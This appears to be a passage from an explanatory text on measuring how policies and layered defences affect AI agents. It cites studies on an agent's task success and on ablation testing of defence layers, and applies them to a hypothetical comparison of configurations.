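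Some policies improve an agent's work because they contain helpful instructions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) tested IBM's CUGA agent on 26 business tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 46.2% without policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. The policies included warnings about unreliable services and step-by-step instructions for complex questions, so the gain doesn't show that restrictions alone make an agent more capable. The test also didn't measure whether the policies prevented attacks.

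Crediting a result to one layer is also difficult when several work together. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that evaluations of 16 of 19 layered defences measured the parts by removing or isolating them. These measurements can be misleading when one layer decides which cases reach the next, because removing that layer also changes what the others handle. The paper recommends a second test that replaces the layer with a fixed response.

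The same problem would affect a comparison of Dana's configurations. Turning off the prompts in A would remove the only check on most harmful calls, while in D the allowlist would still stop some of them. Measuring the value of prompts in A therefore wouldn't show how much they would add to D.
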